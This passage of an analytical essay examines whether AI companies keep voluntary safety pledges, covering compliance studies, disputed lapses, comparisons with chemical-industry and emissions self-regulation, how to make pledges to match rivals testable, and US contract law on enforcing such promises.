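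The expense helps only because it deters unserious companies more than serious ones. If it also cut the serious group to 20 pledges, the chance that a pledging company is serious would fall back to 50%. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats this as a question of "fakeability", or how easy it is to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

The Seoul pledge of 2024 seems to have been easy to sign even for developers with weak safety practices, which makes a signature a poor guide to which developers are safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, seven of which signed at Seoul. The signatories' grades range from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for xAI and the French developer Mistral. Of the two companies that did not sign, the Chinese company DeepSeek also received an F, but Alibaba Cloud scored higher than both xAI and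 Mistral. Nine companies are too few for a statistical test, and a company's practices may have changed since it signed.

### Illustration 2: when a company keeps its word

A company that cares only about money would keep a pledge when C < p × L, where C is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and L is the loss the company suffers if they do.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that pausing a model would cost a company $100 million. If the company secretly carries on, outsiders have a 50% chance of finding out, and exposure would cost it $300 million in lost contracts, staff and goodwill. The expected loss from cheating is $150 million, which is more than the cost of pausing, so the company pauses.

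If the company can amend its pledge at any time by publishing a new version, it no longer needs to cheat. It can change the rule on Monday and continue training on Tuesday. Everyone will see the change, but critics can accuse the company only of changing its mind. If that criticism costs the company $60 million, amending is cheaper than either pausing or cheating, so the company amends.

The right to amend the pledge cheaply has lowered what the company loses by abandoning it from $150 million to $60 million. Better detection cannot restore the larger loss, because the company would choose the $60 million amendment even if outsiders were certain to discover a secret breach. The company will keep the pledge only if pausing costs less than both cheating and amending, so when amending is cheap, the pledge will hold only if pausing is even cheaper. A notice period would make amending more expensive.

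The cost of keeping a pledge also changes over time. If a rival catches up and the same pause would now cost $200 million, the company would rather cheat than pause, even if it had no right to amend the pledge. Wildeford describes the underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each gains by moving faster than the rest. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (May 2025) reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading company told the newsletter in February 2024 that voluntary governance would work only until companies came close to human-level AI and competition took over.

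Executives care about honesty and danger as well as profit, and may keep a promise at a loss. But outsiders can seldom tell in advance which executives would do so, so it matters what a company would lose by breaking its promise.

### How companies scored on the White House commitments

The most thorough check on whether AI companies keep voluntary pledges is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers the eight commitments of July 2023 and all sixteen companies that had signed them by July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside testers attack its models or ran a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met. The researchers excluded leaks, press reports and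 anything published after 31 December 2024.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

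Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. They averaged 34.4% on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, which surprised the researchers, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise the rewards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The highest average, 92.2%, was for marking AI-made images and sound, but half the companies had no models that generate either and passed by default.

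A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. Some of the eleven zeros went to companies that largely do not develop models and may have had few weights to guard.

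A point can also overstate how well a company is doing, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where the company acted in ways that worked against them. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also cannot show that the pledge changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so anyway to sell the models. The researchers did not compare signatories with companies that had not signed, or compare signatories' conduct before and after signing. They think the early signatories scored higher because their business practices already fitted the commitments better. If they are right, when a company signed partly reflected what it was already doing.

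The study does establish that, seventeen months after the first companies signed, the public could not confirm nearly half of what the signatories had promised. In terms of the second illustration, the chance of detecting a breach was low for many of the commitments, especially the one on model weights.

The main assessment from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's index, published that July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June and survey answers from five of the companies. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the other five a D- or lower. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute found such a gap between what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said publicly and what their companies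 did that it called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

These grades measure more than whether companies keep their pledges. The reviewers applied their own standards of good practice and their own weights, so a company could keep every promise and still get a D. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. The index is better evidence of particular facts, such as whether a company has published a framework, than of exact rankings.

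### Lapses and the companies' replies

Schelling observed that a negotiator who wants to retreat from a commitment needs an excuse, preferably a persuasive reinterpretation of the original commitment. Several AI companies accused of breaking a pledge have responded by reinterpreting what they pledged.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on superalignment, the problem of keeping human control over AI systems much more capable than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the effort over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. By then both its leaders had resigned and the company had dissolved it. When US senators asked about the pledge that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always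 meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team.

This is a strained reading, since OpenAI had announced the computing power and the new team in the same sentence. Even the broader version is almost impossible for outsiders to check, despite its exact percentage, because they would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and what it has since counted as safety work. The four years do not end until July 2027, so the company can also say that it still has time.

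A public deadline worked better at Seoul, where signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford listed new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. But xAI's document was a draft, and the company promised a revised version within three months. TechCrunch reported in May that xAI had missed this deadline without acknowledging it on its official channels. The company published the finished framework in August.

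Other signatories were much later. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that signed at Seoul as Zhipu AI, still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute assessed it in 2026. The institute reports that Z.ai defers to government guidance on extreme risks, and its reviewers called this approach "complete passivity". Z.ai may handle risk this way, but that does not explain why it promised a framework of its own.

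Late model cards have caused a similar dispute. A model card, or system card, describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Companies use these cards to meet their White House commitment to report on significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. Obsolete called this first version light on details. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. In August, sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

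OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that none was needed because the model was not at the frontier. This is a reasonable reading of a commitment limited to significant models more powerful than those already on the market. Google's defence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental is weaker, because people were already using the model, and a card lets people learn about a model's risks before they rely on it.

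In 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", a commitment it later withdrew. The promise included writing "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete pointed out that the policy then in force did not fully define ASL-4.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. That answers part of the complaint, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning tests. The main version history did not mention that Anthropic had removed the original commitment, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did. The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that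 Anthropic could change its policy at any time, citing the company's formal approval process.

A reader of the Obsolete article on the Effective Altruism Forum offered another defence. Anthropic had applied the third-level protections as a precaution, without determining that the model needed them, so perhaps it had not yet "reached" ASL-3 and had not technically broken its word. The wording supports this argument, but under that reading the company could postpone the duty for as long as it remained unsure about the model, which is when a warning test is most useful.

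The article mentions another lapse that Anthropic had not responded to by publication. TIME had reported, citing the company's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would appoint three of the five directors by November 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

None of these companies admitted to breaking a promise. In most of these cases, the pledge was worded loosely enough to allow the company's reply, and no outside body was responsible for deciding between the two readings. The clearest exception is xAI's three-month deadline, because anyone could check whether it had been met.

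### Chemical plants and carbon targets

Researchers know more about voluntary pledges in older industries, where they can compare companies that joined with those that did not. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and American chemical companies feared new laws would follow. In 1989 their trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes that every member had to adopt. For years the association had no outside inspectors and did not expel members for failing to comply.

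Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the reports on toxic releases that US law required plants to file. Firms in the programme tended to pollute more than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly than non-members. Joining required little of a firm, and companies with poor records had more to gain from the programme's good name, so membership did not reliably show which firms were clean.

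Later work both supports and complicates this result. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-member plants. But in a companion paper, they found that membership reduced industrial accidents by about three per 100 plants each year, or roughly 69%.

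One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people and attracts less attention. AI pledges may differ in the same way. A developer loses a great deal if thieves take its model weights, so it has its own reasons to keep a promise to guard them. It has much less reason to keep a promise about harms that fall mainly on strangers or that nobody could trace to its model.

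Responsible Care covered well over a hundred firms, many of them unknown to the public, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models and journalists watch all of them. Breaches by AI companies should therefore be easier to notice. But King and Lenox could use emissions figures that the law required every large plant to report. No comparable public register exists for how dangerous a model is or how well a company protects it, so a study like the one that exposed Responsible Care would be very difficult to do for AI.

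Corporate emissions targets are a closer match for pledges with numbers and dates. *Limited Accountability and Awareness of Corporate Emissions Target Outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms whose targets expired in 2020. Of these, 88 firms (about 9%) missed their targets, 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them, and the remaining 60% or so reported success. The pandemic may have helped, since it cut emissions that year.

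Setting the targets had earned the firms more favourable press coverage and better environmental ratings. The press covered only three of the 88 failures to meet them, and the researchers found that failing had no significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. In the terms of the second illustration, outsiders seldom detected a failure, and the firm lost little when they did.

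Even so, most of these firms reported meeting their targets, a better result than the weak penalties would suggest. Some targets were probably easy, and some firms would have cut emissions anyway to save energy. A pause pledge offers no such savings, so the 60% is probably too high an estimate of how often AI companies would keep one.

AI companies receive far more scrutiny than the 88 firms that missed their targets. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, the press reported it at once and critics argued about it for months. It is less clear that the attention harmed the company much, because nobody can say what investors or recruits would have thought of Anthropic if it had kept the pledge.

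## How to test a pledge to match or lead competitors on safety

When Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, it kept some promises that depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI has also made such promises. These relative pledges tie a company to its rivals' standard of safety instead of a fixed one, which suits a company that fears falling behind if it is careful alone. But nobody can check them without knowing what at least two companies are doing.

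### The clauses as written

The latest version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. In an appendix, Anthropic makes three commitments about competitors.

The lead clause applies when Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

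The careful-rivals clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or nearly has, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

The matching clause is easier to trigger. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost. The company will then "make a significant effort to meet or exceed" that standard, but will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

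A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. In July Anthropic added that the overall pace must have increased, so a model would not qualify if AI tools only made up for a slowdown that had other causes. Both promises to delay are therefore inactive until Anthropic decides that a model has reached this level or soon will.

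Even then, one careless competitor can be enough to keep both promises from applying. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one of the rivals has weak safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, the promise that depends on rivals being careful will seldom apply.

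Anthropic also writes that it will "broadly expect to lead the industry" in practices that reduce the risks from models this advanced. This is a prediction, and in the same sentence the company declines to guarantee how safe such models will be.

OpenAI's clause works in the other direction, because it lets the company weaken its safeguards. Under the "Marginal risk" section of its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of danger once it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released a model that poses the same danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. The shorter version in OpenAI's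 *Updating our Preparedness Framework* covers only models that a rival has released, while the full text also covers unreleased ones.

Rivals also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to disclose when this changes the group's assessment. A rival's careless release could therefore lead the group to judge weaker safeguards sufficient without OpenAI invoking the marginal-risk clause.

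This wording may change. In May 2026 OpenAI called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August Axios reported that the company was rewriting it. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it put Astra at that level on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement.

OpenAI's Charter goes furthest. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists this clause among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

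It is no longer clear that OpenAI stands by the promise. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company had left it out of a new set of principles, but the Charter on OpenAI's website still included it in June.

### Seven questions

Outsiders can test a relative pledge if its text answers seven questions:

1. Which rivals? A company can easily lead a weak field.
2. Which measure? A company may refuse dangerous requests reliably and guard its model weights badly.
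3. What evidence? It could be the company's own estimate, published documents or an outside test.
4. By what date? Without one, a company that has fallen behind can always say it is catching up.
5. At what cost? Readers need to know how much money or time the company will give up to keep its place.
6. Who judges? A company that marks its own work has a reason to be generous.
7. What follows from failure? If nothing does, the company loses only some of its reputation.

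The table applies these questions to the five clauses.

| Question | Anthropic: lead | Anthropic: careful rivals | Anthropic: matching | OpenAI: marginal risk | OpenAI Charter: assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rivals? | Any that will soon have a highly capable model | All that have such a model or soon will | Any one competitor | Any developer with a dangerous model and weaker safeguards | Any safety-conscious project with compatible values |
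| Which measure? | A strong argument that risk is contained | Overall risk reduction, with no scale | A significant improvement, with no scale | More protective than the rival, with no scale | Perhaps a better-than-even chance of AGI in two years |
| What evidence? | "Clear" evidence of the lead | "Strong" evidence, then best efforts | "Strong" evidence | Rigorous confirmation, and shared information | Missing |
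| By what date? | Delay until the argument is ready or the lead has gone | Delay until Anthropic catches up | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| At what cost? | Delay, but only while well ahead | Delay, with no stated limit | No more than about the rival's cost | Missing | Giving up the race, on terms to be agreed |
| Who judges? | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Missing |
| What follows from failure? | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

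None of the clauses contains a penalty. Both companies say they will investigate reports that they have broken their frameworks and take proportionate corrective action, but neither specifies what that action would be. Anthropic also promises to commission an outside review about once a year, which will check whether the company followed its main procedures but not whether it chose good safeguards.

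A recent case shows how much an outsider would need to know to apply the matching clause. In November 2026, OpenAI described how it had tightened its safeguards since the Hugging Face attack. It said the responsible approach was to train frontier models with no live internet access, and that it monitors all internal deployments that use tools. To decide whether Anthropic must now match these measures, an outsider would have to know how Anthropic contains its own models, whether OpenAI's methods work significantly better, and what they would cost Anthropic. Even if the clause applied, people could still disagree about whether six months' work by five engineers was a significant effort.

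The Charter's promise may not bind OpenAI if it thinks it is ahead. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and puts its own chance at 70%. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could argue that it expects to get there first and so has no duty to stop. A rival that had made the same promise might be equally confident, and then both would carry on. The promise also competes with another aim in the Charter, where OpenAI writes that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society.

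### A slogan made testable

"We will stay ahead of the industry on safety" answers none of the seven questions. Suppose an invented company, Alder, has one serious rival, Birch, and wants to turn this slogan into a pledge that it could visibly fail. It might write:

> If an independent laboratory finds on 30 June that our best public model answers at least as many of the laboratory's 1,000 dangerous requests as Birch's does, we will spend up to $50 million on fixing ours. If our model still does not answer fewer of them than Birch's on 30 September, we will withdraw it.

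The sentence names Birch as the rival and the number of dangerous requests answered as the measure. The laboratory supplies the evidence and acts as judge. The sentence also includes two dates, a limit on cost and a consequence.

On 30 June, the laboratory finds that Alder's model answers 20 of the dangerous requests and Birch's answers 30. Alder has kept its pledge, though it might have failed if it had chosen another measure.

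| Measure | Alder | Birch | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests answered, out of 1,000 | 20 | 30 | Alder |
| Dangerous answers given to real users each month | 10,000 | 6,000 | Birch |
| Successful attempts to steal model weights, out of 10 staged by testers | 4 | 1 | Birch |
| Yearly spending on safety | $300 million | $100 million | Alder |
| Share of revenue spent on safety | 3% | 5% | Birch |

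Alder's model answers 2% of the dangerous requests it receives, and Birch's answers 3%. But Alder has more users and receives 500,000 of these requests a month, compared with Birch's 200,000, so its model answers more in total (10,000 compared with 6,000). Someone choosing between the two products might care most about the rate, while someone worried about public safety might care more about the total. Alder also spends three times as much on safety as Birch, but that is a smaller share of its revenue.

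A combined score still requires someone to choose how much each subject counts. If a reviewer gives Alder 80 points out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests and 50 for security, and gives Birch 70 and 80, Birch wins by 75 to 65 when both subjects count equally. Alder wins only if refusals count for more than three-quarters of the combined score.

Alder's lead of one percentage point on its chosen measure could also easily be due to chance, because the gap has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the two models' results vary independently. The same rates in a test of 10,000 requests would be convincing. A careful pledge would therefore require a larger test or a minimum margin. Alder should also commit to a measure before the test, because a company that can choose afterwards will usually find one on which it leads.

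### What rivals cannot see

The laboratory in this example could test both models because they were public. It would need both companies' permission to stage thefts of their weights, and neither company has to reveal a model it uses only internally. In November OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a competitor could not test it and knew only what OpenAI chose to disclose about its safeguards.

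Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitor clauses apply, and will have to use its best judgement. To make its own side of the comparison easier to see, it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers and safeguards of its models, including some internal ones. If it decides that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

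But Anthropic may remove trade secrets and sensitive details from the public reports, and OpenAI allows itself similar omissions. Anthropic must compare itself with its rivals only if it considers the risk from the industry's models high and relies partly on its rivals' risks to justify carrying on. Otherwise, it could decide that a rival's safeguard was not worth matching and never publish its reasons.

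### Staying ahead while risk rises

Suppose a year later Alder and Birch have both released new models, and the laboratory repeats its test. Alder's model now answers 40 of the dangerous requests and Birch's answers 60. Alder is still ahead and has kept its pledge. But if each company receives as many dangerous requests as before, the two models together give 32,000 dangerous answers a month, up from 16,000. If the new models are also more capable, each dangerous answer could do more harm.

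Alder could add a fixed limit by promising that its model will never answer more than 20 requests in 1,000, whatever Birch does. Such a limit would have caught the deterioration. But it would also bind Alder when Birch was careless, the situation that made Anthropic unwilling to keep its own fixed standard.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts with weaker requirements for future models than it used to, and will go further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They still welcome the matching clause because it supports a "race to the top", and they encourage other companies to copy it. The clause could start such a race if one company keeps finding cheap improvements and the others adopt them, but not if every company waits for another to go first.

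OpenAI's marginal-risk clause offers some protection against a race to weaken safeguards, because the company may not meaningfully increase overall risk. However, it would measure that increase from a baseline that already includes the risk its rival added. If one freely available model can already help people carry out serious cyberattacks, a second may add little. A third company could then make the same argument, and each would be right about its own model while their combined safeguards got steadily weaker. Williams and Freund also warn that invoking Anthropic's old escape clause would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.

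If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the Risk Report. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. These rules would make a rise in risk harder to hide, but Anthropic could still go ahead.

### Karnofsky's defence of loose clauses

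Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a commitment can influence a company without being ironclad, which is a general answer to the complaint that clauses like these are too vague. In his experience, the old policy worked mainly because everyone at Anthropic knew that its leaders had publicly declared a goal, so anyone who endangered that goal met resistance. On this view, the competitor clauses are useful because they signal Anthropic's intentions to its staff and to rivals that might respond in kind. The company hopes the clauses will help avoid an inadvertent "race to the bottom" if other developers also show that they take safety seriously.

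Karnofsky also thinks that rigid commitments can force a company into expensive action that hardly anyone involved considers wise. A firm commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company correctly anticipates what safety will require, but harder to do the right thing if it guesses badly. Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on protecting its model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller security improvements. A strict duty to match rivals could have the same effect. If a competitor announced an impressive new defence for its weights, Anthropic would have to copy it, even if its security staff would rather spend the money elsewhere.

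Strict clauses may also distort a company's judgement. A duty to match every better safeguard would tempt a company to conclude that its rivals' safeguards were no better than its own, just as the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

These are good reasons to limit the cost of matching and to let a company choose between safeguards, but weaker reasons to leave out a date and an outside judge. Once a year, for example, Anthropic could list the competitors' safeguards it had considered, and say which it adopted and why it rejected the others. It would not have to adopt anything it thought useless, and outsiders would at least learn whether it had looked at its competitors' safeguards.

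Karnofsky accepts that the flexibility to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing. He expects outsiders to compare the companies' actual reports, so that good work by Anthropic puts pressure on the others. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how worried people are about AI.

### What safety ratings can supply

Ratings already provide some of these comparisons. If a company pledged to come first in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, the July 2026 edition would provide the list of competitors, the measure, the evidence, the date and the judges. The company would still have to say how much it would spend to come first and what it would do if it didn't.

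Anthropic leads the index with a C+ to OpenAI's C, but OpenAI scored one point higher than Anthropic when Wang and colleagues rated companies on their White House commitments. The index uses evidence from about a year and a half later, so some of the difference may reflect real changes. The two ratings also measure different things. Each company could cite the rating that favors it to claim that it leads the industry.

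A one-point lead in Wang and colleagues' scoring means very little, because their two scorers initially disagreed on roughly seven of the 30 indicators for an average company. The index's letter grades are too coarse to show how far ahead Anthropic is. Its C+ is also a modest grade for first place, and if every company did worse next year, Anthropic could fall to a D and still lead.

Both ratings also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, so a company that thoroughly describes mediocre safeguards may score higher than one that has good safeguards but doesn't disclose them. If companies tied their pledges to an index, they would have reason to work on whatever the index measures. They could improve their standing in this index by answering the institute's survey, without making any model safer.

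Amodei and Altman both promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators. If the same evaluators worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, they could compare safeguards that neither company publishes. They would have to keep many details secret, but they could report that one company protects its unreleased models less well than the other. That finding would be of little use to a thief, and the public would learn from it that the weaker company had better protections to match.

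## Suing over a broken promise

An evaluator who finds that a company has broken its pledge can report it, but only someone with a legal right of their own can sue. American courts enforce a promise mainly when it is part of a contract, and occasionally when someone relied on it and suffered as a result. State law governs most of these cases. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the rules in its *Restatement of the Law Second, Contracts*. The *Restatement* is not itself law, but courts in most states follow much of it.

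### When a promise becomes enforceable

Under section 2 of the Restatement, someone makes a promise if they express an intention to act, or not to act, and the way they express it justifies the listener in understanding that they have made a commitment. They need not intend any legal consequences. But under section 21 (reprinted in Davis, 2017, *Contracts in United States Common Law*), a clear statement that a promise is not meant to have legal effect may prevent a contract. A company could therefore protect itself with one line saying that its safety policy gives nobody legal rights.

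A contract also needs consideration, which under section 71 means something the speaker sought in return for the promise and the other person gave or promised. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* contrasts "I will give you my car" with "I will give you my car for $10,000". A court will normally enforce only the second promise. Consideration need not be money. In *Hamer v. Sidway* (1891), an uncle had promised his nephew $5,000 for giving up drinking, tobacco, swearing and gambling until he was 21. New York's highest court held that the nephew had provided consideration by giving up things he was legally free to do.

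A promise to wait also needs consideration, meaning something given in return, to be legally binding. In June 1874, John Dodds offered to sell George Dickinson some property in England for £800, and wrote that the offer would stay open until nine on Friday morning. On Thursday he sold the property to someone else. The judges held that he was free to sell, since Dickinson had given him nothing for waiting. A published pledge to pause has the same weakness, because the public gives the company nothing in exchange.

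One justification for this rule is that people may promise carelessly when they ask for nothing in return. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* quotes this justification from the legal scholar Stanley Henderson. A safety policy that a company spent months writing and its board approved is hardly a careless promise, but the rule still applies to it.

A promise that its maker may drop at will is illusory, and under section 77 it cannot serve as consideration for a return promise. But an older treatise, Chest of Books' *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, explains that a promise is illusory only if its maker's choice is unlimited. A pledge that a company could withdraw only after giving notice would therefore not be illusory.

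Under Section 90, a court may enforce a promise even without a bargain, which is called promissory estoppel. The person making the promise must reasonably expect it to make someone act, it must have that effect, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court may award less than it would for breach of an ordinary contract. Davis describes a related rule in construction. If a main contractor wins a job with a bid that relied on a subcontractor's price, and the subcontractor then tries to withdraw, a court may hold the subcontractor to that price unless the subcontractor's own terms ruled this out. AI companies could similarly argue that their own terms prevent enforcement, since they usually state that they may revise their policies.

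Finally, a person outside a contract can sometimes enforce a promise in it. Someone named in a life insurance policy, for example, can claim the money without having signed anything. Section 302 limits this right to intended beneficiaries, the people the parties meant to have it. Anyone else who would gain if the parties kept their word is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue.

### One pause pledge, five plaintiffs

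In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling if its safety procedures fell behind. Suppose the company had trained a model past that point while the pledge was in force, without amending the policy or declaring an emergency, and five people had sued it for breaking its promise.

A customer who pays to use Claude has a contract with Anthropic, but that contract is for access to a model, and the pledge was in a separate document. Even if she relied on the pledge when she chose Claude over a rival, she received the service she paid for, so a court would struggle to find an injustice. Her claim would be much stronger if Anthropic had agreed in the terms of service to follow the September 2023 policy for as long as she subscribed. A complaint that the pledge misled her into buying would fall under consumer-protection law.

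Anthropic raises its money from investors, but suppose a foundation read its pledge to pause and gave the company $5 million for safety research. If the foundation simply handed over the money, it made a gift and did not bargain for the pledge. It could try promissory estoppel, but Anthropic might answer that it spent the money on safety research, as the foundation wanted. The foundation would have a contract claim if Anthropic had promised in a grant agreement to pause in return for the money, and to repay the grant if it did not.

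The employee has the best case for promissory estoppel. Suppose she believed the pledge and so turned down a job that paid $100,000 a year more. Her employment contract exchanges work for pay and does not mention pausing. But Amodei has asked recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, which suggests that the company knows such pledges influence them. The company's best defence is that she should not have relied on a policy it had openly reserved the right to revise. That defence would be strong if Anthropic had revised the policy first, as it did in February 2026, but in this scenario it broke the policy while the old text still applied.

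She would have a better case still if a senior manager had assured her by email, before she accepted the job, that Anthropic would pause even if its rivals did not. A clause in her offer letter would be better than an email. For example, it could promise her a year's pay if she resigned because the company had broken or withdrawn the pledge.

The investor has a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor rights that others lack. If Anthropic repeated the pledge in the letter and signed it as part of the investment, she has a contract. But she may lose if the company signed after she had paid. NYU Law's *Contracts Outline* (2008) describes a California case, *Jara v. Suprema Meats* (2004), in which a man had invested in a business that his son ran with a partner. The son and the partner then promised not to raise executives' pay unless all three agreed. The court found no contract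 because they made this promise after he had invested.

The investor should also check whether her letter refers to the policy "as amended from time to time". If it does, Anthropic could have avoided the commitment by amending the policy, so she would have done better to attach a dated copy. Even with perfect wording, she may be unable to prove a loss, because skipping the pause might have made her shares more valuable. A right to sell them back at an agreed price would solve that problem.

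The member of the public has given Anthropic nothing and probably did not change his plans because of the pledge. He is not a third-party beneficiary either, because the pledge is not in any contract. Even if Anthropic had put it in a contract with the US government, he would probably lose. The law firm Severson describes a case in which a box supplier tried to enforce a defence contract, claiming that it required a type of box nobody else made. The court presumed that the supplier was only an incidental beneficiary, and the supplier could not show that either party meant to give it rights. For the member of the public's claim to survive, the contract would have to say that he, or a group he belongs to, may enforce the pause. A company is unlikely to give this right to the whole public, but could give it to one named organisation.

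### Wal-Mart's code for its suppliers

Outsiders may have nothing to enforce even when a company puts its code of conduct into a contract. In 1992 Wal-Mart wrote standards for its foreign suppliers on matters such as pay, hours, forced labour and child labour, and made them part of its supply contracts. Factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart in 2005. They alleged that it knew suppliers often broke the standards, that only 8% of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that inspectors were pressured to write favourable reports.

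The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true, but it still ruled against the workers in July 2009 in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (available on FindLaw). The workers had relied on a sentence stating that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities", to monitor the standards. The judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect without accepting a duty to do so, although the sentence looks like a promise when read alone. The sentence came under the heading "Right of Inspection", in a paragraph that listed penalties for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect.

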